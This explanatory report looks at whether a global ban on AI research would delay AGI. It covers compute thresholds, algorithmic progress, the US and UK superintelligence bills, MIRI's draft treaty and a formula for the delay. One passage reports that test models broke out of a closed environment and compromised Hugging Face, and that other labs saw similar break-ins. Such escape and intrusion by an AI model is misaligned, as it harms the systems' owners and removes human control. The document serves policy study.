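# Would a global ban on AI research delay artificial general intelligence, and what would enforcing it take?

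## How AI systems improve, and who is asking for a ban

Under a global ban on advanced AI, governments would agree to prohibit the research and very large computations that could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive work. Most current proposals focus on a later stage, superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Supporters of a ban believe that such systems could escape human control and perhaps kill everyone. Opponents doubt that anyone could enforce a ban and fear that it would hand the technology to whichever country cheated. Even people who agree about the danger disagree about how long a ban would delay AGI. That depends largely on what AI progress consists of and how much of it governments can restrict.

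### Training, inference and computing power

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted each next word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. Later stages of training set the model tasks, such as writing a working program, and adjust the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Using the finished model is called inference. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and weeks or months, but it produces a file that anyone who has it can copy and run on far less hardware. Stopping training therefore wouldn't prevent people from copying and using existing models.

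The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations in it, measured in FLOP. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. Two of these produce the prediction, and four work out the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text thus takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is just under 10²⁵, the threshold above which a bill in the US Congress would pause development, as Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2026).

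The work runs on specialised chips. One H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia launched in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual in training, and real runs achieve perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, ten thousand H100s would need about a month to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and a hundred would need about eight years. Enforcement schemes tend to start with chips because a large run needs many of them at once and very few companies can make them. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count stocks in H100-equivalents.

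A developer can improve a model by using more computation or by using it more effectively. The evidence that more computation helps comes from patterns that researchers call scaling laws. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as computation grows, by roughly a tenth for every tenfold increase. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, goes further in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), where he describes the laws as predicting an exponential rise in general cognitive capabilities. The measured curve describes only prediction error. Lower error has so far continued to bring more useful abilities, but no theory guarantees that it will keep doing so.

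The second route is better methods, such as a new network design, cleaner data or a more efficient way to train. Better methods reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. If they double in efficiency over a year, 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP will achieve what took 10²⁵ before, and a legal limit on the size of training runs (a training cap) will allow models that it would have stopped a year earlier. A training cap restricts only computation, whereas a research ban would prohibit work on the methods themselves, regardless of how much computation it uses. Inspectors would find the ban much harder to enforce, because people can share a method in a paper or simply remember it. The two routes overlap, because researchers learn which ideas work by running experiments, which also need chips.

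### Where AI stands, and when AGI might arrive

AI systems have begun to do some of this research. By June 2026, Amodei wrote, they were producing most of the code at the major AI companies. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei added that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its next generation. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. In its full form, a model would build its successor with no human involved. Amodei sees the process up close but also has a commercial interest in how it is perceived. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is more guarded. It describes itself as "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, but warns that capabilities could outrun human oversight on the present course, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global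 AI Safeguards*.

In 2026, some actions by AI systems alarmed people who had paid no attention to forecasts. OpenAI disclosed in July that models being tested had broken out of a closed environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta then reported break-ins by their own models, and the office of Senator Bernie Sanders cited these incidents as the reason for legislation, as MeriTalk reports in *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). In November, a mathematician at Anthropic said he believed he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, while working with Claude. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports the claim but cautions that nobody has verified it.

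Forecasts of AGI lie decades apart. In June Amodei thought that another year or two of scaling, to 2027 or 2028, would probably produce what he calls powerful AI, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which is a higher bar than AGI in most respects. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the combined answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. Asked when machines could take over every occupation, researchers in the same survey gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same event, so much of the spread comes from wording. The survey is three years old, and its respondents had not seen today's systems.

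The delay from a ban is measured from the date AGI would otherwise arrive, so uncertainty about that date makes any estimate of the delay uncertain too. Suppose a ban began in 2027 and doubled the time remaining until AGI. It would delay AGI by one year if AGI was otherwise due in 2028, and by twenty years if it was due in 2047.

### From a forum thread to two bills

People worried about AI were debating how long a ban would delay AGI well before legislators took an interest. In an early exchange on an internet forum, one commenter was not convinced that a serious global ban would delay AGI by only a few years, since AI research is hard. The commenter also questioned whether the extra time would help, because humanity might go extinct in some other way first.

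The strength of that reply depends on when the ban begins. Difficult research slows sharply when it loses people, money and machines, but a ban cannot undo what researchers have already finished. A ban that began in 2027 would come after researchers had discovered scaling laws, companies had built the data centres, and thousands of engineers had learned the trade.

The public campaign began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause for six months the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. The laboratories did not pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of AI for about two decades, responded in *TIME* magazine that the letter did not go nearly far enough, and proposed an international ban on large training runs.

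In October 2025 campaigners tried again, with a narrower target and no end date. According to Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, their statement demanded a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Lord Hunt, a Labour peer and former minister, wants Britain to lead the effort. The signatories came from across the political divide. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

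ControlAI, a non-profit founded by Andrea Miotti, campaigns for a ban and drafted the bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligence in Britain, let the government monitor and restrict the resources needed to build it, and promote an international prohibition, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). More than 70 members of the two Houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach, Stan reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Few private members' bills, which individual MPs introduce without the government, become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gives Sobel's little chance.

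The American counterpart, from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause all advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. It would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements. A safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind are among the laboratory staff who have endorsed it by name. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) rated its chances as poor in the Republican-controlled Congress.

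Democrats then won both chambers in November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari promptly called for a pause, regulation and a ban. The bills will still be hard to pass. They lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The voters also gave no clear mandate. Landes counts about 33 successful local measures against data centres, and finds that electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure drove most of them.

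### Why the laboratories say "pace"

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development in September 2026, but not for a ban. Anthropic's Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. He wants laboratories to take enough time to make each model safe, and to let outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so safety researchers would have had little to study. Today's models can do both, and he believes that even an extra year or two, if developers spent it on safety, would greatly reduce the risk. On this view, a short delay now would be more useful than a longer one starting in 2023 would have been.

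Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law for frontier companies. One provision would bar developers, for an initial 60 to 90 days, from using a much more capable new model to build its successors, except for safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he would rather block models that pass set levels of capability without matching gains in safety than cap computation, and that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He still opposes a full stop, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that careful developers can make it safe.

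Supporters of a ban find this inadequate. Miotti argues that a slower route would still lead to superintelligence, which would be just as dangerous. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI objects that nothing in the plan would prevent a dramatic acceleration from today's pace, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal policy group, notes that the one federal bill Anthropic has lobbied for contained none of the measures Amodei describes. Amodei's commercial interest is a reason to check his claims, but it doesn't refute his point about authoritarian states, and Miotti accepts that a ban in one country would fail. Miotti proposes that a coalition of strong countries forbid superintelligence at home, reach agreements with others, and use Western control over chips to verify compliance and deter violations.

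The two men disagree less on this point than their slogans suggest. If outsiders could reliably detect and stop a secret project, there would be much less reason to fear that a dictatorship would develop AGI first, though the benefits would still be lost. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, took a middle position at Davos in January 2026, saying he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same. Hunt cites the remark with approval but sees no sign that the companies can arrange a pause themselves.

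### What governments have done since

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the United States opposed any form of "globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it. According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*, he argued that America leads the greatest technological change since the Industrial Revolution and that controls would stifle growth. He has also warned that international rules could hold the country back in its race with China. Anyone who believes that AI will decide economic and military power has reason to take that warning seriously, since a state that stopped while its rival continued in secret might never recover its position. Trump did concede that the technology has "some bad elements". Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* explains that "super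 intelligence" is his administration's preferred term for AI in general, so an American document on "super intelligence" may not be about the systems that Sanders and Sobel want to outlaw.

The US government has accepted narrower arrangements. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that a June executive order set up a voluntary process for developers to show the government their models before release. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. After they met again in November, the US treasury secretary said both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* records that no written statement included this. Xi has called for laws, monitoring and emergency response to keep AI under human control, but he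 has not proposed a ban either.

Britain has moved closer to the campaigners' view of the problem than to their proposed ban. In September the government rejected a proposed emergency power to shut down rogue models, saying that blocking AI in Britain would not prevent its development elsewhere, as LBC reports in *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026). The campaigners also object to Britain acting alone. The Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake planned to press for an international agreement in a Commons debate on 26 October (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*). On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was at a tipping point. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* commits him to seeking a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The compact has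 four aims: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. It does not aim for a prohibition, and the summit that is supposed to approve it is in late November 2027, near the start of the period in which Amodei expects powerful AI.

In September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration at the United Nations that AI must stay under human control, Aguirre notes in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026). A binding treaty takes much longer. UN bodies first took up autonomous weapons in 2013, and negotiations for a treaty on them recently suffered another setback, which Goldberg discusses with the security specialist Renata Dwan in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*.

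## What exactly would be prohibited

Negotiators would have to settle what the treaty forbids before they could discuss inspections or penalties. They could prohibit large training runs, research on methods, publication of that research, or the production and possession of AI chips. Banning only one of these would still leave ways to improve AI.

### Four possible targets

A cap on training computation is the easiest prohibition to define, because it is a number. It would not restrict existing models or research on methods. It also would not cover computation during inference, so developers could still improve a finished model's answers by letting it work longer on each question.

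A research ban would have the opposite gap, because companies could still train ever larger models with existing methods. The richest could keep advancing for as long as they could buy chips.

If governments banned only publication, a discovery at one laboratory would spread to others more slowly, but the laboratory that made it could still use it. The leading companies already keep much of their research secret. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, for example, gave neither the model's size nor its training method. A publication ban would therefore most restrict universities and companies that release their work openly.

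Governments could also restrict hardware. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a mild restriction, a moratorium on building new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). Existing data centres would keep running. In a draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), a data centre includes the buildings and all stationary equipment, down to the server racks. Even a complete ban on AI chips would leave researchers free to work on paper and on ordinary computers, and they might find methods that need no special chips.

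### A draft treaty with limits on training, chips and research

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) combine several of these restrictions in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. They want to stop development before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, a point earlier than their title suggests.

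The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval and would have to train under monitoring. Smaller runs would need no permission. The upper limit is a tenth of the figure in the Sanders bill, and companies have already passed it. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and gpt-oss-120B, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download, at about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using such models, but nobody could lawfully train new ones at that scale. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what size of run is dangerous, so they chose a low limit and would let the parties change it.

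Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At the 40% efficiency typical of real training runs, 16 H100s take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. A small company could therefore do modest work outside a monitored facility, but a single cluster of that size would be too slow for a prohibited run.

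The draft lets the world keep its chips, which is risky because a government that openly broke the agreement could start training almost at once. Scher and colleagues estimate that scrapping the chips and the factories might set such a government back by a decade or more. They accept the shorter warning because keeping the chips would let people go on using existing AI.

The research limits cover work that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Developers training medium-sized models could use only methods from an approved list. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in one of these training runs, they would treat it as evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

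An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions. These two governments would have the largest say over which parts of machine learning stayed legal everywhere. The stated reason for keeping the council small is that it could change the rules quickly. A researcher in Brazil or India could reasonably object that their field might become illegal without their government having a vote.

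The draft may also be out of date. It warns that controls on training would be enough only if they came before anyone had trained an AI that could substantially automate AI development. After that, governments would have to police inference too, which would be far more intrusive. If Amodei is right that AI is already speeding up work on its successors, that point is close or has passed.

### Why limit research as well

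Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but defend them in this case, mainly with a calculation. They cite an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a run just under 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, would in a little over four years match what a 10²⁴ FLOP run achieves now. Sixteen H100s could complete such a run in less than three weeks. Governments could keep lowering the thresholds, but eventually they would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

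Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Governments would have time to adjust to a steady trend, but a jump of that size might come without warning. Researchers might even find an approach, quite different from today's neural networks, that needs too little computation for any FLOP limit to catch.

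Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make a similar argument in *Why a research ban?*, on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that a single paper, which introduced the transformer in 2017, set off the development of language models. They concede that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some might share results through underground networks. But they expect that a ban on publishing new algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations", and that police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest, who would have far less money than researchers have today.

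The 99.9% is a guess. If it is right, a few dozen people at most would remain, since Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to contribute to frontier research. The remaining researchers' progress would depend on how often new methods must be tested in large experiments. If such tests are usually necessary, the training cap would already slow research, and a separate ban would add little while considerably restricting scientific freedom. If a few people with sixteen chips can make an advance as important as the transformer, a cap without a research ban would fail within a few years.

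### Definitions in the American and British bills

Both bills begin by describing the kind of AI their sponsors fear. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the American bill defines artificial superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

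An earlier version of the bill covered more systems. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar listed systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. When they introduced the bill, their press release, carried in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, used "exceeds" and "most domains" instead. The earlier wording covered AGI. The later wording might allow a system that equalled a good human researcher at everything but surpassed them at nothing, unless it could also disempower humanity. A company could then run thousands of copies of that system to work on superintelligence. Casar says the bill would also halt AI that develops new AI in place of humans, which would close part of the gap.

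Neither wording settles which humans count. A prosecutor could argue that current models already outperform the average adult at most written tasks, while a company would compare its model with the best specialist in each field. The bill's pause on advanced AI is much easier to apply because it sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Once the pause ended, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell such systems. But the threshold would also become outdated. If methods kept improving threefold a year, in about two years developers could do with 10²⁴ FLOP what takes 10²⁵ today.

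The ban would apply to anyone who develops, deploys, acquires or distributes superintelligence, and people who break the law recklessly could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Recklessness broadly means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that an executive wanted to build superintelligence.

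The definition in Sobel's bill in Britain depends on the harm a system could do, not on its intelligence. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the test is whether a system could seriously damage national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". A program that did nothing except break into government networks might therefore qualify, while a system that outdid every living scientist would not if it had no way of getting round the authorities.

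A definition of this kind creates a timing problem, because evaluators cannot test what a system can do until it exists. By then, if the campaigners are right about the danger, the system may already be beyond control. The British bill addresses this by controlling "precursors", which Mondaq describes as resources or inputs that could materially contribute to superintelligence. Chips would clearly fit that description, and training data and research methods might. Much of the bill's practical effect would therefore depend on what ministers chose to call a precursor. Other countries would have to settle on the same list before joining the international agreement that the campaigners seek in ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

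### Banning the attempt

A ban could prohibit the attempt to build AGI, whatever methods or machines it involved. A poster on an internet forum for people concerned about AI asked what such a law would look like, and noted that criminal law often depends on intent, as it does for murder and, in part, for insider trading. The poster did not expect the law to be watertight. Most researchers want to publish their work and have society think well of it, so many would leave a field that had become criminal even if they were unlikely to be caught.

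An intent test would not need a FLOP threshold that goes out of date, and it would not restrict neuroscientists or chip designers who had no interest in AGI. It would be easy to apply at first because several companies openly say they are trying to build AGI, but they would presumably soon rewrite their mission statements. A company could then say it was making a general assistant for scientists, and the questioner conceded that a definition broad enough to cover such an assistant would be hard to write.

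Another participant objected that making research illegal would not ensure that nobody does it, including intelligence agencies. Until the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export, yet the software spread around the world. An intent-based law might well drive researchers out of university departments, but it would do little to stop a government that wanted AGI for itself, because that government would decide whom to prosecute.

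### Plan A, a slowdown in place of a ban

The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of AI development, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It presents its recommendation as a story in which the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, let AI advance to the level of human experts, and pause before going further. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the agreement. The group chose to write a story in which the plan works, so the delay is not evidence of what a real treaty would achieve. Expert-level AI is also close to AGI, so Plan A would delay AGI by much less than it delays superintelligence.

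In the scenario, AI improves mostly because governments allow more computing power, while they deliberately hold back better algorithms. Any remaining research has to be public. Critics who favour a stricter ban think this is a mistake, because anyone could then use a breakthrough. One of them would confine advanced work to researchers with security clearance, and place Chinese officials in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones.

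Supporters of Plan A answered that if only the two governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, either could secretly run it on its own chips, and neither could be sure that the other had not. They added that secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether AI was safe. The critics still have a point about the chips, because Plan A would leave the world with far more computing power than MIRI's draft would, and whoever found a much better algorithm could use all of it.

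### Hard cases

The table shows how five borderline cases would probably fare under each kind of rule. Courts, ministers or a treaty's technical body might decide some of them differently.

| Case | Training cap | Research limits in Scher and colleagues | Intent test | US bill | UK bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A paper that halves training costs | Allowed | Banned | Banned if the aim is AGI | Allowed | Restricted if ministers count methods as precursors |
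| Interpretability research | Allowed | Up to the technical body | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| A more efficient AI chip | Allowed | Banned if it hinders verification | Allowed | Allowed | Probably restricted as a precursor |
| A self-driving system | Allowed below the cap | Allowed with approved methods | Allowed | Allowed below 10²⁵ FLOP | Allowed |
| A finding in neuroscience | Allowed | Allowed at first | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |

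A paper that halved training costs would have the same effect as doubling the cap. A research ban is meant to stop such work, but the paper would also let a hospital or university train a useful small model with half the money and electricity. If an AI system had devised the method, the provision of the American bill that Casar describes might apply to the system but not to the method. Under Plan A, governments would try to slow such research but would want any results made public.

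Interpretability research is the study of what happens inside a model, for instance which of its parameters make it refuse a request. Safety researchers hope to use it to detect deception, but it can also help engineers build better models. In 2022 Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues designed a faster type of language model partly by testing candidates on a task that came from interpretability research. A cautious technical body might therefore restrict the subject. Under MIRI's plan, that could prolong the ban. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it only once researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in AI safety, which could take much longer without interpretability.

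A more efficient chip would let a developer reach a given number of FLOP sooner and with less electricity. The legal limit on training would stay the same, and so would the limit on holdings, since regulators would count a chip four times as fast as an H100 as four H100-equivalents. But a secret data centre would be easier to hide, because it would need fewer chips and less power. MIRI's draft could restrict the chip's design for that reason. Weather forecasters, drug designers and film studios, who use similar chips, would then have to use slower and more expensive machines.

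Scher and colleagues exempt self-driving cars by name, along with other AI built for a single purpose, but the exemption covers the research behind these products less fully than the products themselves. An engineer who invented a safer way to train a driving system could not use it in a medium-sized run until it was on the approved list, and people might die in accidents that the new method would have prevented. Driving software is also no longer clearly separate from general AI. In 2024, researchers at Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, built an experimental driving model on top of Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI. Under the treaty, Waymo could keep using an existing Gemini model, but Google could not train a new one above the cap, even for Waymo's use.

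These rules would probably not cover a discovery about how the brain learns, at least at first. MIRI's draft would begin with machine learning and extend to other routes to superintelligence only if they looked promising. Yet the brain learns a great deal on about 20 watts, and explaining how might lead to the very efficient kind of AI that the draft's authors fear. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel worked out how cells in a cat's brain respond to lines and edges. Two decades later Kunihiko Fukushima used their findings to design a neural network, the forerunner of modern image recognition. To prevent that, a censor would have had to suppress a basic discovery about vision, and the treatments for childhood eye disorders that came from it, twenty years before anyone saw its use in computing.

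## How to calculate the delay

The delay is the date AGI arrives with a ban minus the date it would have arrived without one. It can be much shorter than the ban. Suppose AGI would have arrived in 2029, but governments banned AI research from 2027 to 2047 and a secret project built AGI in 2032. The twenty-year ban would have delayed AGI by three years. Even a ban that nobody evades will usually delay AGI for less time than the ban lasts, because researchers will still make some progress. The delay would be longer than the ban only if the ban did lasting damage, for instance if laboratories closed and a new generation had to relearn the work.

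Anyone who predicts a long delay is making four claims:

- The ban removes most of the people, money, chips and shared results that AI research depends on.
- What remains produces only slow progress.
- Evasion, whether by a signatory in secret or by a country that never signed, does not make up the difference.
- The ban lasts.

If each of the four claims has an 80% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. This slightly understates the chance of some delay, since a ban that partly fails still slows research.

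The effect of evasion depends on which countries join the ban. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. These estimates cover only the time needed to match today's most advanced AI. Reaching AGI would take longer, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how much longer.

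### A simple formula

Let R be the number of FLOP that a training run would need to produce AGI with today's methods, and K0 the size of today's largest run. Each year developers multiply the size of the largest run by c, and better methods divide the computation needed by g. After t years the largest run is K0 × cᵗ and the requirement is R / gᵗ. AGI arrives when the two are equal, which gives the waiting time without a ban:

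T0 = ln(R/K0) / (ln c + ln g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Now suppose a ban holds the largest run at Kb and slows the improvement of methods to gb a year. Only the methods still improve, so the waiting time becomes:

Tb = ln(R/Kb) / ln gb

The delay is Tb − T0. Suppose AGI needs a hundred times the compute of today's largest training run, the compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year, and methods become three times as efficient each year. Without a ban, developers would close the gap in about 1.7 years. The table shows the delay in years under four versions of a ban.

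| Largest run still allowed | Methods keep improving 3× a year | Methods slow to 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Same as today's largest | 2.5 | 9.7 |
| 1% of today's largest | 6.7 | 21 |

The 10²⁴ FLOP cap in MIRI's draft treaty would be at least as strict as the lower row. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, so the cap is about 0.5% of that.

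Rearranging the formula shows how much depends on R, the number that nobody knows:

Delay = ln(K0/Kb) / ln gb + ln(R/K0) × [1/ln gb − 1/(ln c + ln g)]

The term before the plus sign is the time that better methods need to make up for smaller runs. It doesn't depend on R, so cutting the largest run to 1% of its present size adds the same delay however far off AGI is: 4.2 years if methods improve threefold a year, or 11.4 years if they improve 1.5-fold. The rest of the delay grows with the distance to AGI. If AGI needed ten thousand times the compute of today's largest run, it would be 3.4 years away without a ban. Freezing runs at their present size would then delay it by 5 years if methods improved threefold a year under the ban, or by 19 years if they improved 1.5-fold.

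The same reasoning applies to a temporary ban. If governments froze the size of runs for five years while methods improved 1.5× a year, and developers then resumed where they had left off, AGI would arrive about 4.3 years late. If methods improved 3× a year instead, AGI would arrive 4.2 years into the ban. Developers might resume from further ahead if they had stockpiled chips or ideas. A secret project would have its own, smaller value of K, and the delay depends on whichever project reaches AGI first.

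As long as gb is above 1, Tb is finite. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) likewise concludes that a limit on computation will not pause AI development by itself. To stop progress altogether, governments would have to divide the cap by gb every year. That would mean a tenfold cut about every six years if methods improved 1.5× a year, or about every two years if they improved threefold a year.

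### What the formula leaves out

R is unknown, and attempts to estimate it have not narrowed it down much. The *Direct Approach Interactive Model* from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives a range of possible values. It treats its underlying method as an upper bound, so it shifts the whole range towards lower numbers. Mistakes about g matter too. Ajeya Cotra's forecast, which compared AI training with the computation done by brains, originally put the median date for AGI at around 2050. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports Scott Alexander's criticism that this may have been more than a decade too late, because Cotra underestimated how fast methods were improving.

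AGI may also require more than computation. If today's methods lack something essential, such as a way to go on learning from experience after training, then no run would be large enough and R would have no finite value. AGI would then depend on a discovery, and a training cap would delay AGI only by slowing that discovery. The limit may instead be data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of people doing every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating. To the extent that data is the limit, AGI is further away than the formula implies, but restricting chips would delay it less.

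At the other extreme, R could already be below K0. Existing models might become AGI with better tools or more computation per question, in which case a ban on training would be too late.

The growth rates may not stay constant either. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used a doubling of training computation every six months, or fourfold a year, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) used 4.1× for notable models. Both are a little below the fivefold growth in the illustration. Epoch AI also notes that models have recently improved without much growth in training computation. If training runs would only have doubled each year without the freeze, freezing them holds developers back less, and the delay at threefold improvement falls from 2.5 years to 1.6.

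### How fast methods improve

The threefold rate behind MIRI's draft comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which a model's effective size and effective amount of data grew by a fixed percentage each year, even if its actual size and data stayed the same. The best fit implied that the computation needed for a given accuracy halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an improvement of about 2.7× a year, with a range of 1.8× to 6.3×. Epoch AI reports that a later calculation with updated data widened the range to between 1.5× and 64×.

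These figures cover only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The calculation also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly false. Gundlach and colleagues cite Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting for biases in this kind of data might cut the total improvement about tenfold. That total was about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, so the correction would lower the annual rate from about 3× to about 2.4×.

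Newer models did better in a study that used a wider range of tests, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) to place all the models on one scale of capability. To estimate how much capability extra computation adds, they compared larger and smaller models within three Llama families, each of which Meta had trained with a single recipe. They attributed the remaining improvement at the frontier to better methods and data. Their central estimate of this improvement was sixfold a year, but it depended heavily on which family they used, and the full range was 1× (no improvement) to 50×. When they looked only at the models with the best methods at each date, the estimate was about 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×.

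The same study estimates the effect of a compute freeze almost directly. Frontier models were gaining about 0.55 units of capability a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would still add about 0.3 units a year if training computation were held fixed. Progress would continue at a little over half speed, so a freeze would multiply the remaining wait by about 1.8. This calculation does not use R, but it is still very uncertain. Better methods could add anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so a freeze could multiply the wait by anything from 1.1 to 5.5. The calculation also assumes that researchers carry on as before, which they could not do under a research ban.

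MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest of the well-known estimates. For each level of ability, the author found the models that had reached it with the least training computation so far, and measured how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. A weighted average gave about 60× a year and the median 16×. After considering other research, the author settled on 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. Some of the individual results are absurd, including a 30,000-fold annual improvement at one level of ability. That trend began with Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of computation, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less. In the discussion under the paper, one critic argued that such a wide spread made the method unreliable, but still predicted a roughly 13-fold improvement over the following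 year by the same measure, which is not far from the author's 20×.

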